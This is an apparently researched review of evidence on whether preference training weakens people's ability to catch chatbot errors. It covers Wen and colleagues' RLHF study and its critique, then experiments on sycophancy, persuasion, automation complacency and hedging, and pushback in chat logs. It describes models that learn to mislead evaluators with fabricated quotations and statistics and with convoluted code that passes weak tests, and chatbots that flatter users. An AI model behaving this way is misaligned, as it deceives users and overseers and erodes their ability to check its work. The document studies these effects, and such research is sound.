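The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the right answer and the wrong answer that people had chosen most often. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of that problem's tests. Problems had an average of 34 tests.

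The researchers fine-tuned a small model for each task on sample answers, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. Those were the checkpoints from before RLHF. They then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

1. The task-specific reward for reading came from a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions.
2. The general reward for reading came from a reward model fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers.
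3. The programming reward was one point if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests, and nothing otherwise.

The programming reward involves no human preferences. Wen and colleagues chose it to imitate a hurried checker, because people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

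The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. They sampled 250 questions for each task. The readers had the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer, enough time to read about a fifth of an average passage at an ordinary speed. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Nobody knew which checkpoint an answer came from, and the researchers paid more for correct verdicts ($3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task).

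### How many errors people missed

Participants rated their confidence that an answer was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Mistaken verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
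| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. Wen and colleagues report that the false positive rate (last column) rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points (65.1 − 41.0 and 47.9 − 29.6). The relative increases are 59% and 62%.

The false positive rate covers only questions that both checkpoints got wrong. This makes the comparison unusually fair in the reading task, where each question has only two options. Both checkpoints must have given the same wrong answer, so only their arguments for it differed. In the programming task, the wrong programs could contain different bugs, some of which may have been harder to find.

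The size of the effect is uncertain. The sampling method implies about 100 wrong answers per checkpoint in each comparison, so if each answer received one verdict, the margin of error on the increases is about 13 points. The researchers also counted an unsure verdict of 50% as not approving the answer, which made it an error when the answer was right. That may be partly why mistaken verdicts reached 58.5%, which is worse than guessing.

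Participants missed more errors in the trained model's output, but not because they tried less. Readers used the full three minutes at both checkpoints. Students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers under the two rewards and for 90% of the students, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people.

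### Why the errors were harder to catch

Before RLHF, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot. It might defend one answer at first and the other by the end, or invent evidence unrelated to the question. After RLHF, it still invented evidence, but more convincingly. For a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics presented as quotations. One participant agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason. Its arguments were also more consistent after RLHF, and their logical gaps were harder to see.

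The trained programming model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. The students found the logic hard to follow, so they relied on running tests, and wrong programs often passed all three to five tests they wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, while the earlier checkpoint's program passed 58.3%. Yet the student's tests caught the earlier program's error at once and missed the errors in the trained model's program.

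To test whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge a subset of 160 questions. Accuracy improved, and false positives rose much less than with the original rewards. The reading model's explanations stayed unconvincing, so the people judging them often said they weren't sure. This comparison suggests that imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, made errors harder to catch.

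### Problems in the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and reran part of the experiment. They had planned to build on the work, but noticed that their trained reading models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the original fine-tuned checkpoint, before any reinforcement learning, chose B for 88.5% of questions.

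They traced this to the code that prepared the stories. During training, it cut each one to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to settle the question. So in most cases, the model being trained could only guess and make its guess sound good.

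The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could not verify that a quotation was real or that the story supported the answer. A plausible argument for the wrong answer could score as high as one for the right answer.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. The reward rose as before, but accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

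Chandna and colleagues also ran a version with the new model and prompts but without the full stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the story produced most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They attribute the original fall entirely to the missing story text, but this result suggests that the new model or prompts also played a part. They did not test those two changes separately.

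The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged the dense, unreadable programs that students struggled with. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

The rerun left out three parts of the original study:

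- Nobody judged the new model's answers, so the human study remains unrepeated.
- Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward, though they expect it to have the same flaw because that reward model never saw the stories either.
- They inspected the programming data and code but did not repeat the training.

They cite a tight computing budget, since each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

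### The reply

The original authors replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They called their work a model organism, a system that researchers build with a known flaw to study the flaw's effects. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended because they had not told the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception directly. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They also argued that popular training software commonly cuts text short, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

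The defence of the reward model has some merit, since the studies of raters showed that people often reward answers they haven't been able to verify. But a hurried rater can still look up a suspicious quotation, while this reward model had no source to check it against. Chandna and colleagues also point out that judges in the research that inspired the design had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

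Withholding most of the story from the model answering the questions is harder to defend. Raters' lack of time doesn't explain why a chatbot should answer questions about a document it can't read in full. The original paper also described its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and mentioned neither restriction, so readers had reason to think the results would apply to ordinary products.

However, the model trained on true correctness did become more accurate. That run probably used the same shortened stories. If so, the model could still learn something about which answers were right, and the missing text does not fully explain why accuracy did not improve under the other rewards.

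Neither side's evidence settles how training would affect people's judgement in a sound version of the experiment. The rerun measured how often the model was right, but not how often people caught its errors. The model was 72% accurate, and training may have made its wrong answers more convincing.

Suppose the false positive rate rose as much as it did in the original study with the general reward, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Out of 100 answers, people would approve about 24 wrong ones before training (51 × 0.467) and 20 afterwards (28 × 0.702), even though they would catch a much smaller share of the errors. A rise in accuracy therefore can't rule out a fall in the share of wrong answers that people push back on.

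The human results remain good evidence that people can miss more errors when training rewards answers that merely look right. The reading task shows this most clearly for questions that neither the model nor the reward model can answer. The critique applies less to the programming result, but the reward there was based on two easy tests rather than on preferences. Neither result gives a usable estimate of how much ordinary preference training weakens people's ability to catch errors. Chandna and colleagues themselves consider the risk plausible and accept that it has appeared in products trained on users' reactions.

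### Other experiments with people

No later study appears to have repeated the full comparison, in which people judge a model's known errors from just before and just after preference training, though several come close.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant with 200 participants. They trained two versions of Llama-3-8B with DPO, using preferences from a larger model that played the customer. For one version, the simulated customer judged the conversation as soon as it ended, while for the other, it first learned whether the chosen product met its needs. Each participant then used one version to find a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. Participants couldn't see the products' features, so they had to ask the assistant.

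| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A choice scored −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with 1 for the lowest price. Participants rated the two assistants almost equally until they found out what they had bought. This closely resembles the case of the grant applicant who thanks the chatbot for the wrong date.

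The participants had their own task and weren't told to look for errors, so they were more like ordinary users than the participants in the reading task. But they had no independent way to check what the assistant told them, and they could only choose from a few set questions, so they couldn't challenge it. The study also had no group using the model from before preference training, so it shows that the timing of feedback matters, but not whether either version misled people more than that earlier model would have. Liang and colleagues did follow the model through training with simulated customers. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while the value of the customers' choices fell.

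*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score rose to more than 80%, and four kinds of misleading language became more common in a shopping test, including claims that are true but give a false impression. These measurements describe the answers and their ratings, so they don't show whether a reader looking for a misleading claim would have found it.

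In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 56,283 political conversations to predict how much each reply would shift the user's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. With two open Llama models, this method moved participants' opinions by an extra 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and added about one checkable claim per conversation.

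In three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the training and prompting methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. People can therefore be more convinced by a chatbot that gives them more false claims to dispute. However, the training rewarded persuasion, while raters in ordinary preference training aren't asked which answer changed their minds. The researchers also measured people's opinions before and after each conversation but didn't measure how many false claims they noticed.

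People can also find answers harder to check after training that involves no preferences. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct solutions. They took solutions from three points in training and gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. The contractors could reliably tell right from wrong in the earliest solutions, but were slower and less accurate on later ones, especially for problems the model couldn't reliably solve. Over training, the solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unreadable.

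This conflicts with the much smaller side effects that Wen and colleagues found when they trained on correctness. The effect may depend on the task and the length of training. Many developers now also train on verifiable problems, so researchers who test a finished chatbot could blame preference training for harm that came from this other training.

Kirchner and colleagues also found a way to reduce the problem. They trained a smaller model to recognise correct solutions, then rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the smaller one rated highly. After several rounds, the larger model was better at maths than at the start of training, and contractors could judge its solutions about as well as they could at the start. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. The method also relied on problems with known answers, so a developer could not apply it directly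 to most everyday requests.

### Looking for errors and thinking to look

Participants in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were asked to judge whether each answer was right, and they earned more for correct judgments. The grant applicant has no such instruction and would have to think of questioning the date unprompted. People who have come to expect a system to work may stop monitoring it, which researchers call automation complacency.

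Wen and colleagues initially hired 45 readers, had each judge ten practice arguments, and kept 35. They dropped readers with very low accuracy, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. That makes sense in a study of whether careful people can spot errors, but a study of pushback should keep such readers because blind agreement is one of the behaviours it needs to measure.

The participants also judged a finished answer and couldn't reply to the chatbot. In a real conversation, someone who selected "not sure" might have asked for a source, and someone who spotted an error might have left without mentioning it.

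For a user to challenge a wrong answer, three things have to happen:

challenge rate = share examined × share of those errors found × share of those mentioned

Wen and colleagues had people examine every answer and record a verdict, so their experiment measured something close to how often people find the error in a wrong answer they examine. With the task-specific reward, the share of wrong answers that readers did not approve fell from 59% to 35%. If ordinary users examined one wrong answer in five and mentioned every error they found, and training changed only their ability to find errors, the share of wrong answers they challenged would fall from 12% to 7%. If a more reassuring manner also halved the share of answers they examined, it would fall to 3.5%. The experiment could not detect that second drop, because its participants examined every answer.

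## Testing how agreeable, confident answers change checking

Psychologists have long studied how well people check a machine's work when they have other things to do, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. In newer experiments, researchers give people access to a chatbot, or change how agreeable or confident its answers are, and record how people respond. They don't change the model's training, so their results concern only how users react to features of an answer, not whether training produces those features.

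### Why people stop watching reliable machines

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured automation complacency with a flight simulator. Students steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system handled engine faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, and the students were supposed to notice. For some students the system caught the same share of faults throughout, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. Students noticed about 82% of the missed faults when reliability varied, but about 33% when it was constant. When monitoring the system was their only task, they did it well in both cases.

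People get few reminders that a machine can fail when its reliability is constant, and when its reliability is high, each check is less likely to find a mistake. Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes and always reveals any mistake. On average, a user would find a mistake every ten minutes if one answer in five were wrong, but only every 100 minutes if one in 50 were wrong. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo found in 2007 that people monitored a simulated system less well as it became more reliable.

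*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on how people monitor automation and concluded that they become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. This complacency affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't remove it.

Warnings don't help much either. In a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students knew that an automated aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, they missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time. A warning doesn't remove the other tasks competing for people's attention or tell them when to check.

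In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey let some trainees see an automated aid make mistakes and only told others that mistakes could happen. Those who had seen the mistakes later checked more of the relevant information than the others did, though some complacency remained.

Bahner and colleagues measured complacency by comparing the information people looked at with the information they needed to verify an automated aid's diagnosis. This is better than counting missed faults, because someone who checks a reliable machine as often as its reliability warrants will still miss some of its failures. A chatbot study could do the same by recording whether users opened the source that would have exposed an error.

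### What carries over to chat

Chatbot users are in a similar position to these operators. The applicant is busy with a cover letter, has probably had good answers before, and would have to stop work to check the date. If preference training makes a chatbot right more often, its users may gradually check each answer less, even if its tone stays the same. They would then catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, although part of the drop in checking would be a reasonable response to better answers. A short experiment could miss this change, since complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in the 1993 simulator.

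According to slides published by NASA, the more of a task a machine takes over, the greater the benefits when it works and the greater the problems when it fails. An applicant has fewer chances to spot a mistake when a chatbot finds the notice, picks out the deadline and plans the application around it than when it only finds the notice.

Other findings apply less well to chatbots. The flight simulators displayed independent instruments next to the automated aid, while a chatbot user often has to leave the conversation to find other evidence. Chatbot accuracy also varies by subject, so good answers about grammar may give users too much confidence in answers about deadlines. But users can ask a chatbot where a claim comes from, which the students could not do with the engine monitor. The engine monitor also could not flatter anyone or sound friendly, so complacency research can't show how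 agreement or tone affects checking.

### Five things an experiment could measure

Experiments with chatbots have measured several kinds of behaviour and opinion, which don't always change together.

| Measure | How it could appear in the grant example |
|---|---|
| Trust | The applicant rates the chatbot as reliable. |
| Reliance | The applicant plans around Monday. |
| Effort | The applicant thinks hard about the answer or writes a detailed reply. |
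| Verification | The applicant opens the agency's notice. |
| Pushback | The applicant asks where the date comes from, or disputes it. |

An applicant who distrusts the chatbot might check the notice without saying so in the conversation. Another might ask for a source, receive an invented one, and still rely on the wrong date.

### Having an answer available

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, an AI model that almost always got these details wrong. In all but the first experiment, the researchers used stored copies of its answers.

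In the first two experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6% and 3%. In a later experiment that displayed the AI's advice automatically, the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

Another of the experiments asked people how confident they were in each answer. With the AI available, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Some people who would otherwise have answered correctly must therefore have given the AI's wrong answer instead.

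Participants' reliance on the advice could have been sensible delegation to a tool they expected to be reliable, since many people are used to chatbots that are usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it couldn't have been, because the advice was usually wrong, but they acknowledge that they didn't test advice that was usually right. In the experiments without incentives, a wrong answer also had no consequences for participants.

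These experiments measured reliance and confidence. Participants could not question the advice they received, and the researchers did not record whether anyone looked up the answer elsewhere.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions that people can work out for themselves but that have a tempting wrong answer. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask GPT-4o about each of seven questions. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

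In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, 359 participants answered questions with or without access to a chatbot. Those without it answered 45.8% correctly. Those with access answered 71.0% correctly on questions where the chatbot was right and 31.5% where it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

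The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many people reach the same wrong answers without it. On questions where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower than without it, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those questions. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, it caused a wrong answer in about 27% of those consultations (14.3 / 52.8).

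Like Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave measured reliance and confidence rather than pushback. Access to a chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

Having any answer available may lower scrutiny, regardless of the model's training. The 1999 flight aid had a similar effect without preference training. Comparing chatbot users with people who have no chatbot therefore can't isolate the effect of preference training. Comparing checkpoints largely avoids this problem because both groups see an answer, and only the kind of answer differs.

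Simply having an AI's answer can change people's behavior so much that an experiment has little room to detect an effect of the answer's style. If people with an AI decline to answer only 3% of questions, a more confident AI can lower that figure by three percentage points at most. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected about 20% of its wrong answers, which leaves more room to detect an effect of style.

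### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) compared an agreeable chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, with one that endorsed them less often. The researchers asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

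Afterwards, people who had used the agreeable version rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. In a second experiment, 804 people read about a conflict and an AI's response to it, then answered as if they were the person involved. The agreeable response raised their rating of how right that person was by about two points. Agreement had these effects whether the chatbot sounded human or machine-like.

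Greater trust might lead people to check less. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, with the odds about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in trust. They did not vary trust experimentally, so other differences between people could explain this. Cheng and colleagues varied how agreeable their two chatbots were, but they measured trust and opinions, not whether people checked or disputed anything. The chatbots also gave different advice, so counting objections would not have shown whether agreeableness changed how people scrutinised equally doubtful answers.

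The gap between the two chatbots may also be much larger than the change from preference training. Suppose one chatbot always endorsed users, the other never did, and the effect was proportional to the share of endorsements. If training raised that share from 40% to 50%, people's ratings of how right they were would rise by about 0.1 points instead of 1.

Hall and Hart (2026) included an ordinary chatbot in a similar comparison, which Lee (2026) describes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article on agreeable AI. Their 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with its default behaviour. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more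 depth. The default chatbot affected enjoyment and engagement much as the validating one did.

The length and depth of users' replies measure effort, but they are hard to interpret here because a chatbot that disputes a user's view can prompt a longer reply. Someone who writes three paragraphs defending a decision to end a relationship might still accept a wrong deadline without checking it.

Lee attributes the default chatbot's behaviour to training that rewards answers people like. That is plausible given what raters and reward models favour, but Hall and Hart did not test the same chatbot before preference training. Their experiment could also have missed a modest difference between the default and validating chatbots, because with 146 people in each group it could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about a third of a standard deviation.

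### Tone and expressed doubt

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested how a chatbot's manner affects trust in false information. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. A conversational manner also weakened their belief that machines lack intuition and judgement. PRISM-X found that fine-tuning made chatbots behave more like friends, and this friendlier behaviour might have a similar effect. But Liao and Sundar's results are evidence about trust rather than pushback, and a friendly chatbot might also make some users more comfortable asking questions.

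Expressing doubt in an answer can make people rely on it less. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and were right more often, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

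The phrase that worked is almost the same as the hedge that Fein and colleagues found reward models penalise. The PRISM-X results leave it uncertain whether preference training removes such hedges. If it does, users lose a cue that helps them reject wrong answers. But a chatbot doesn't have to sound emphatic to be believed. In experiments with users, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied heavily on plain statements with no expression of certainty.

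How much a hedge helps depends on where it appears. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and users check 40% of hedged answers but only 10% of plain ones:

| Hedges | Answers checked | Wrong answers checked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 |
| On 20 answers chosen at random | 16 | 3.2 |
| On 15 wrong answers and 5 right ones | 16 | 6.5 |

Users check the same number of answers when hedges are well placed as when they are random, but twice as many of the answers they check are wrong. Counting only the total number of checks would hide this difference. It could also make removing useless hedges look harmful, because users would check less even though they would lose little protection.

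### Explanations and sources

Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations increased people's confidence in chatbot answers even when the answers were no more accurate. PRISM-X found that fine-tuning lengthened answers, so it may also increase users' confidence in them.

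In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested how explanations and sources affected 308 people's reliance on a chatbot's answers. Explanations again increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Users can check a claim against a source, but an explanation may only make the claim more believable. A link to the agency's notice would help the applicant if it led to the right page and the applicant opened it. Adding that agencies often set Monday deadlines would make the wrong date sound more likely without giving the applicant any way to check it. If preference training makes answers more detailed, its effect on checking will therefore depend partly on whether the extra detail is evidence that users can inspect.

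Sources can also make pushback a misleading measure, because users may push back less when checking is easier. An applicant with a link to the notice doesn't need to ask where the date comes from. They can open the notice, find Friday and carry on without telling the chatbot.

### Paying people to be accurate

Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether money would make people more careful. In three of their experiments, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows how this changed the results among people with access to AI advice.

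| Version of the experiment | Declined to answer, without → with incentives | Correct, without → with incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Rule explained once, advice on request | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| Rule repeated at each question, advice on request | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| Rule repeated at each question, advice shown automatically | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

Incentives helped, but people still answered many questions they should have left blank. In the first version, people with the AI got about 81% of the questions wrong and 17% right, losing an average of about 38 cents over six questions. They could have avoided any loss by leaving every question blank. People without the AI lost an average of about 8 cents.

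In that version, incentives reduced how often people asked for advice, from 5.44 to 4.93 times out of six, and improved their accuracy, but hardly changed their confidence. A study that measured only self-reported confidence would not have detected the improvement in accuracy.

Shaw and Nave got a larger improvement by combining payment with feedback. Some of the 450 people in their third experiment earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each question they answered correctly, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

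These people received payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The feedback may have mattered a lot because it showed them that the chatbot was often wrong, much as the trainees in the 2008 study learned from seeing an aid fail. Chatbot users seldom get such prompt feedback.

More time alone may not lead people to check a chatbot's answers. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, those limited to 30 seconds per question followed the chatbot's wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without a time limit. This doesn't contradict the research on workload, because a time limit differs from a second task that competes for attention, and consulting the chatbot used up some of the 30 seconds.

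### Making people think first

Designers can also build a pause into the product. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs, called cognitive forcing, with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Depending on the design, people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to reveal it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did.

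A similar approach works with complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that operators monitor a machine better if it occasionally hands control back to them. In the grant example, the chatbot could sometimes ask the applicant to read the deadline from the notice before it gives an answer.

People dislike the extra work these designs require. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, the designs that most reduced reliance on wrong suggestions received the worst ratings. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the users who need them most may benefit least. A developer who trains on users' ratings, or uses them to choose between versions, would tend to remove such a feature even if it worked.

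Forced checks also take time on answers that were already right. If a check takes two minutes and five of 100 answers are wrong, checking everything takes 200 minutes to catch at most five errors. A developer could save time by asking for a check only when the chatbot is likely to be wrong or when a mistake would be serious, but this requires the chatbot to estimate its own reliability well.

Verification tools require less of users. McVerry reports Liao and Sundar's finding that giving people a website for checking claims made them more sceptical of AI-generated information. Scepticism is useful mainly when the answer is wrong, so such a tool needs testing with both right and wrong answers. The NASA slides suggest that showing users what an automated system is doing could reduce the harm from failures while keeping the benefits. But the studies of explanations show that information about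 an answer can also make people accept it when it is wrong, so a developer would need to test whether a particular display helps people catch errors.

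## Reading the evidence from real conversations

Chat logs record how people behave when they ask their own questions, whereas people in experiments mostly work on tasks that researchers chose. Researchers have now labelled hundreds of thousands of replies from these logs. The logs show which answers users push back on and in what kinds of conversation, but not how the same users would have replied to a model without preference training.

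### What comes before a check or a challenge

The pushback rate of 28.7% in the opening section comes from a larger set of 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Biswas and Lin took these from 98,007 conversations in WildChat and in ShareChat, which collects conversations that people had made public. Users pushed back on 30.3% of checkable answers in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. This gap could reflect differences between the chatbots, since the ShareChat conversations they analysed involved chatbots from four companies and the WildChat ones only OpenAI's models. But people may also be more likely to publish a conversation in which they caught a mistake, so the gap is weak evidence about training.

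Biswas and Lin also estimated how much more often users checked or challenged answers with particular features, relative to accepting them, after adjusting for topic, model, answer length and position in the conversation. For answers that expressed uncertainty, the ratio was 1.10 for checks and 1.04 for challenges. Ratios of that size would raise pushback from the average rate of 28.7% to between 29.5% and 30.7%. If hedges caused the whole difference, removing them would lower pushback on the affected answers by about two points at most.

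The true effect could be larger or smaller. Chatbots may hedge more on questions they are likely to get wrong, which would make hedges look more effective than they are. A hedged answer also commits the chatbot to less, so users have less to contradict. In technical help, users checked hedged answers slightly more often (a ratio of 1.08) but challenged them less often (0.86).

Links had a stronger association. Answers with a web address drew more checks (1.73) and more challenges (1.86) in an analysis that adjusted for the platform but not the exact model version. This may be because sources give users something to dispute, but sceptical users may also be more likely to ask for links. Only 1.33% of answers contained a web address, while 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority.

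Pushback is also concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five replies to checkable answers, users pushed back in at least 70% of those replies. About 14% of technical-help conversations were in that group, compared with 5% of writing conversations. If a new model attracts more people who want help with writing, its average pushback rate could fall even if nobody becomes less critical.

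Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to push back if they had also done so at the previous opportunity. When Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, the difference was −2.9 points overall, and only 3 to 4 points in the longer conversations. Most of the repetition comes from differences between conversations, such as a demanding user or a task the chatbot handles badly, so one objection does not seem to trigger the next.

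Because of this clustering, a log contains less information than its size suggests. Differences between conversations account for about 21% of the variation in pushback. By the standard formula for clustered samples, 1,000 replies from 200 conversations of five replies each are worth only about 550 independent replies:

1,000 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.207) ≈ 547

The labels are also a limit because the classifier's recall is unknown. If it misses more pushback after some kinds of answer than others, that error alone could produce a ratio as small as 1.04. Biswas and Lin also had no record of which answers were wrong.

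### When the chatbot takes a side

Users push back more when a chatbot disagrees with them. Huang selected WildChat conversations in which the user had stated a position and the chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed it. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main comparison used 855 challenges and 922 endorsements.

Preference training could therefore reduce pushback just by making a chatbot more agreeable. For answers that take a side:

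pushback rate = share that endorse × 8.2% + share that challenge × 20.5%

If half of the answers endorse the user's position, the pushback rate is 14.4%. If training raises that share to 70%, and users push back on endorsing and non-endorsing answers as often as before, the rate falls to 11.9%. This drop would come from the change in the mix of answers, not from users scrutinizing them less.

The size of this effect depends on how openly the chatbot would otherwise have disagreed. Huang picked challenges from the top 0.6% of a computer-generated ranking, so most were blunt. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8–10% of users pushed back, with a confidence interval of roughly 2% to 22%. If 9% of challenged users pushed back, the same rise in endorsements would lower pushback only from 8.6% to 8.4%. Chatbots often word their disagreement so softly that users miss it, which may be why ordinary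 challenges drew little pushback.

An AI judge also rated whether the chatbot's position was correct.

| What the chatbot did | Pushback when the judge thought it correct | Pushback when the judge thought it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Endorsed the user | 7.2% | 12.2% |

By these labels, an error raised pushback by about five percentage points, while a challenge raised it by about twelve. This is weak evidence that users care more about being contradicted than about being misled. Two AI judges agreed only moderately about correctness (a kappa of 0.52), and mislabelled answers would make users look less sensitive to errors than they are. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled about 150 of the challenges, pushback was 14% for correct ones and 27% for incorrect ones. The "incorrect" challenges were often unnecessary objections or refusals rather than factual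 mistakes.

The right-hand column approximates how often users push back on wrong answers, and this rate also depends on the chatbot's stance. If half of a chatbot's wrong answers endorse the user's view and half challenge it, users push back on 18.0% of them. If 70% endorse it, the rate falls to 15.7%. Counting only wrong answers therefore doesn't remove the effect of agreement, so researchers also need to compare wrong answers that take the same stance.

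Huang's comparison has other weaknesses. Nobody assigned the chatbot's stance at random, and the challenges and endorsements came from different searches, so they differ in topic and date. People also left more often after a challenge. In a random subset of 300 conversations, Huang counted people who left as not pushing back and found pushback after 14.0% of challenges and 6.7% of endorsements.

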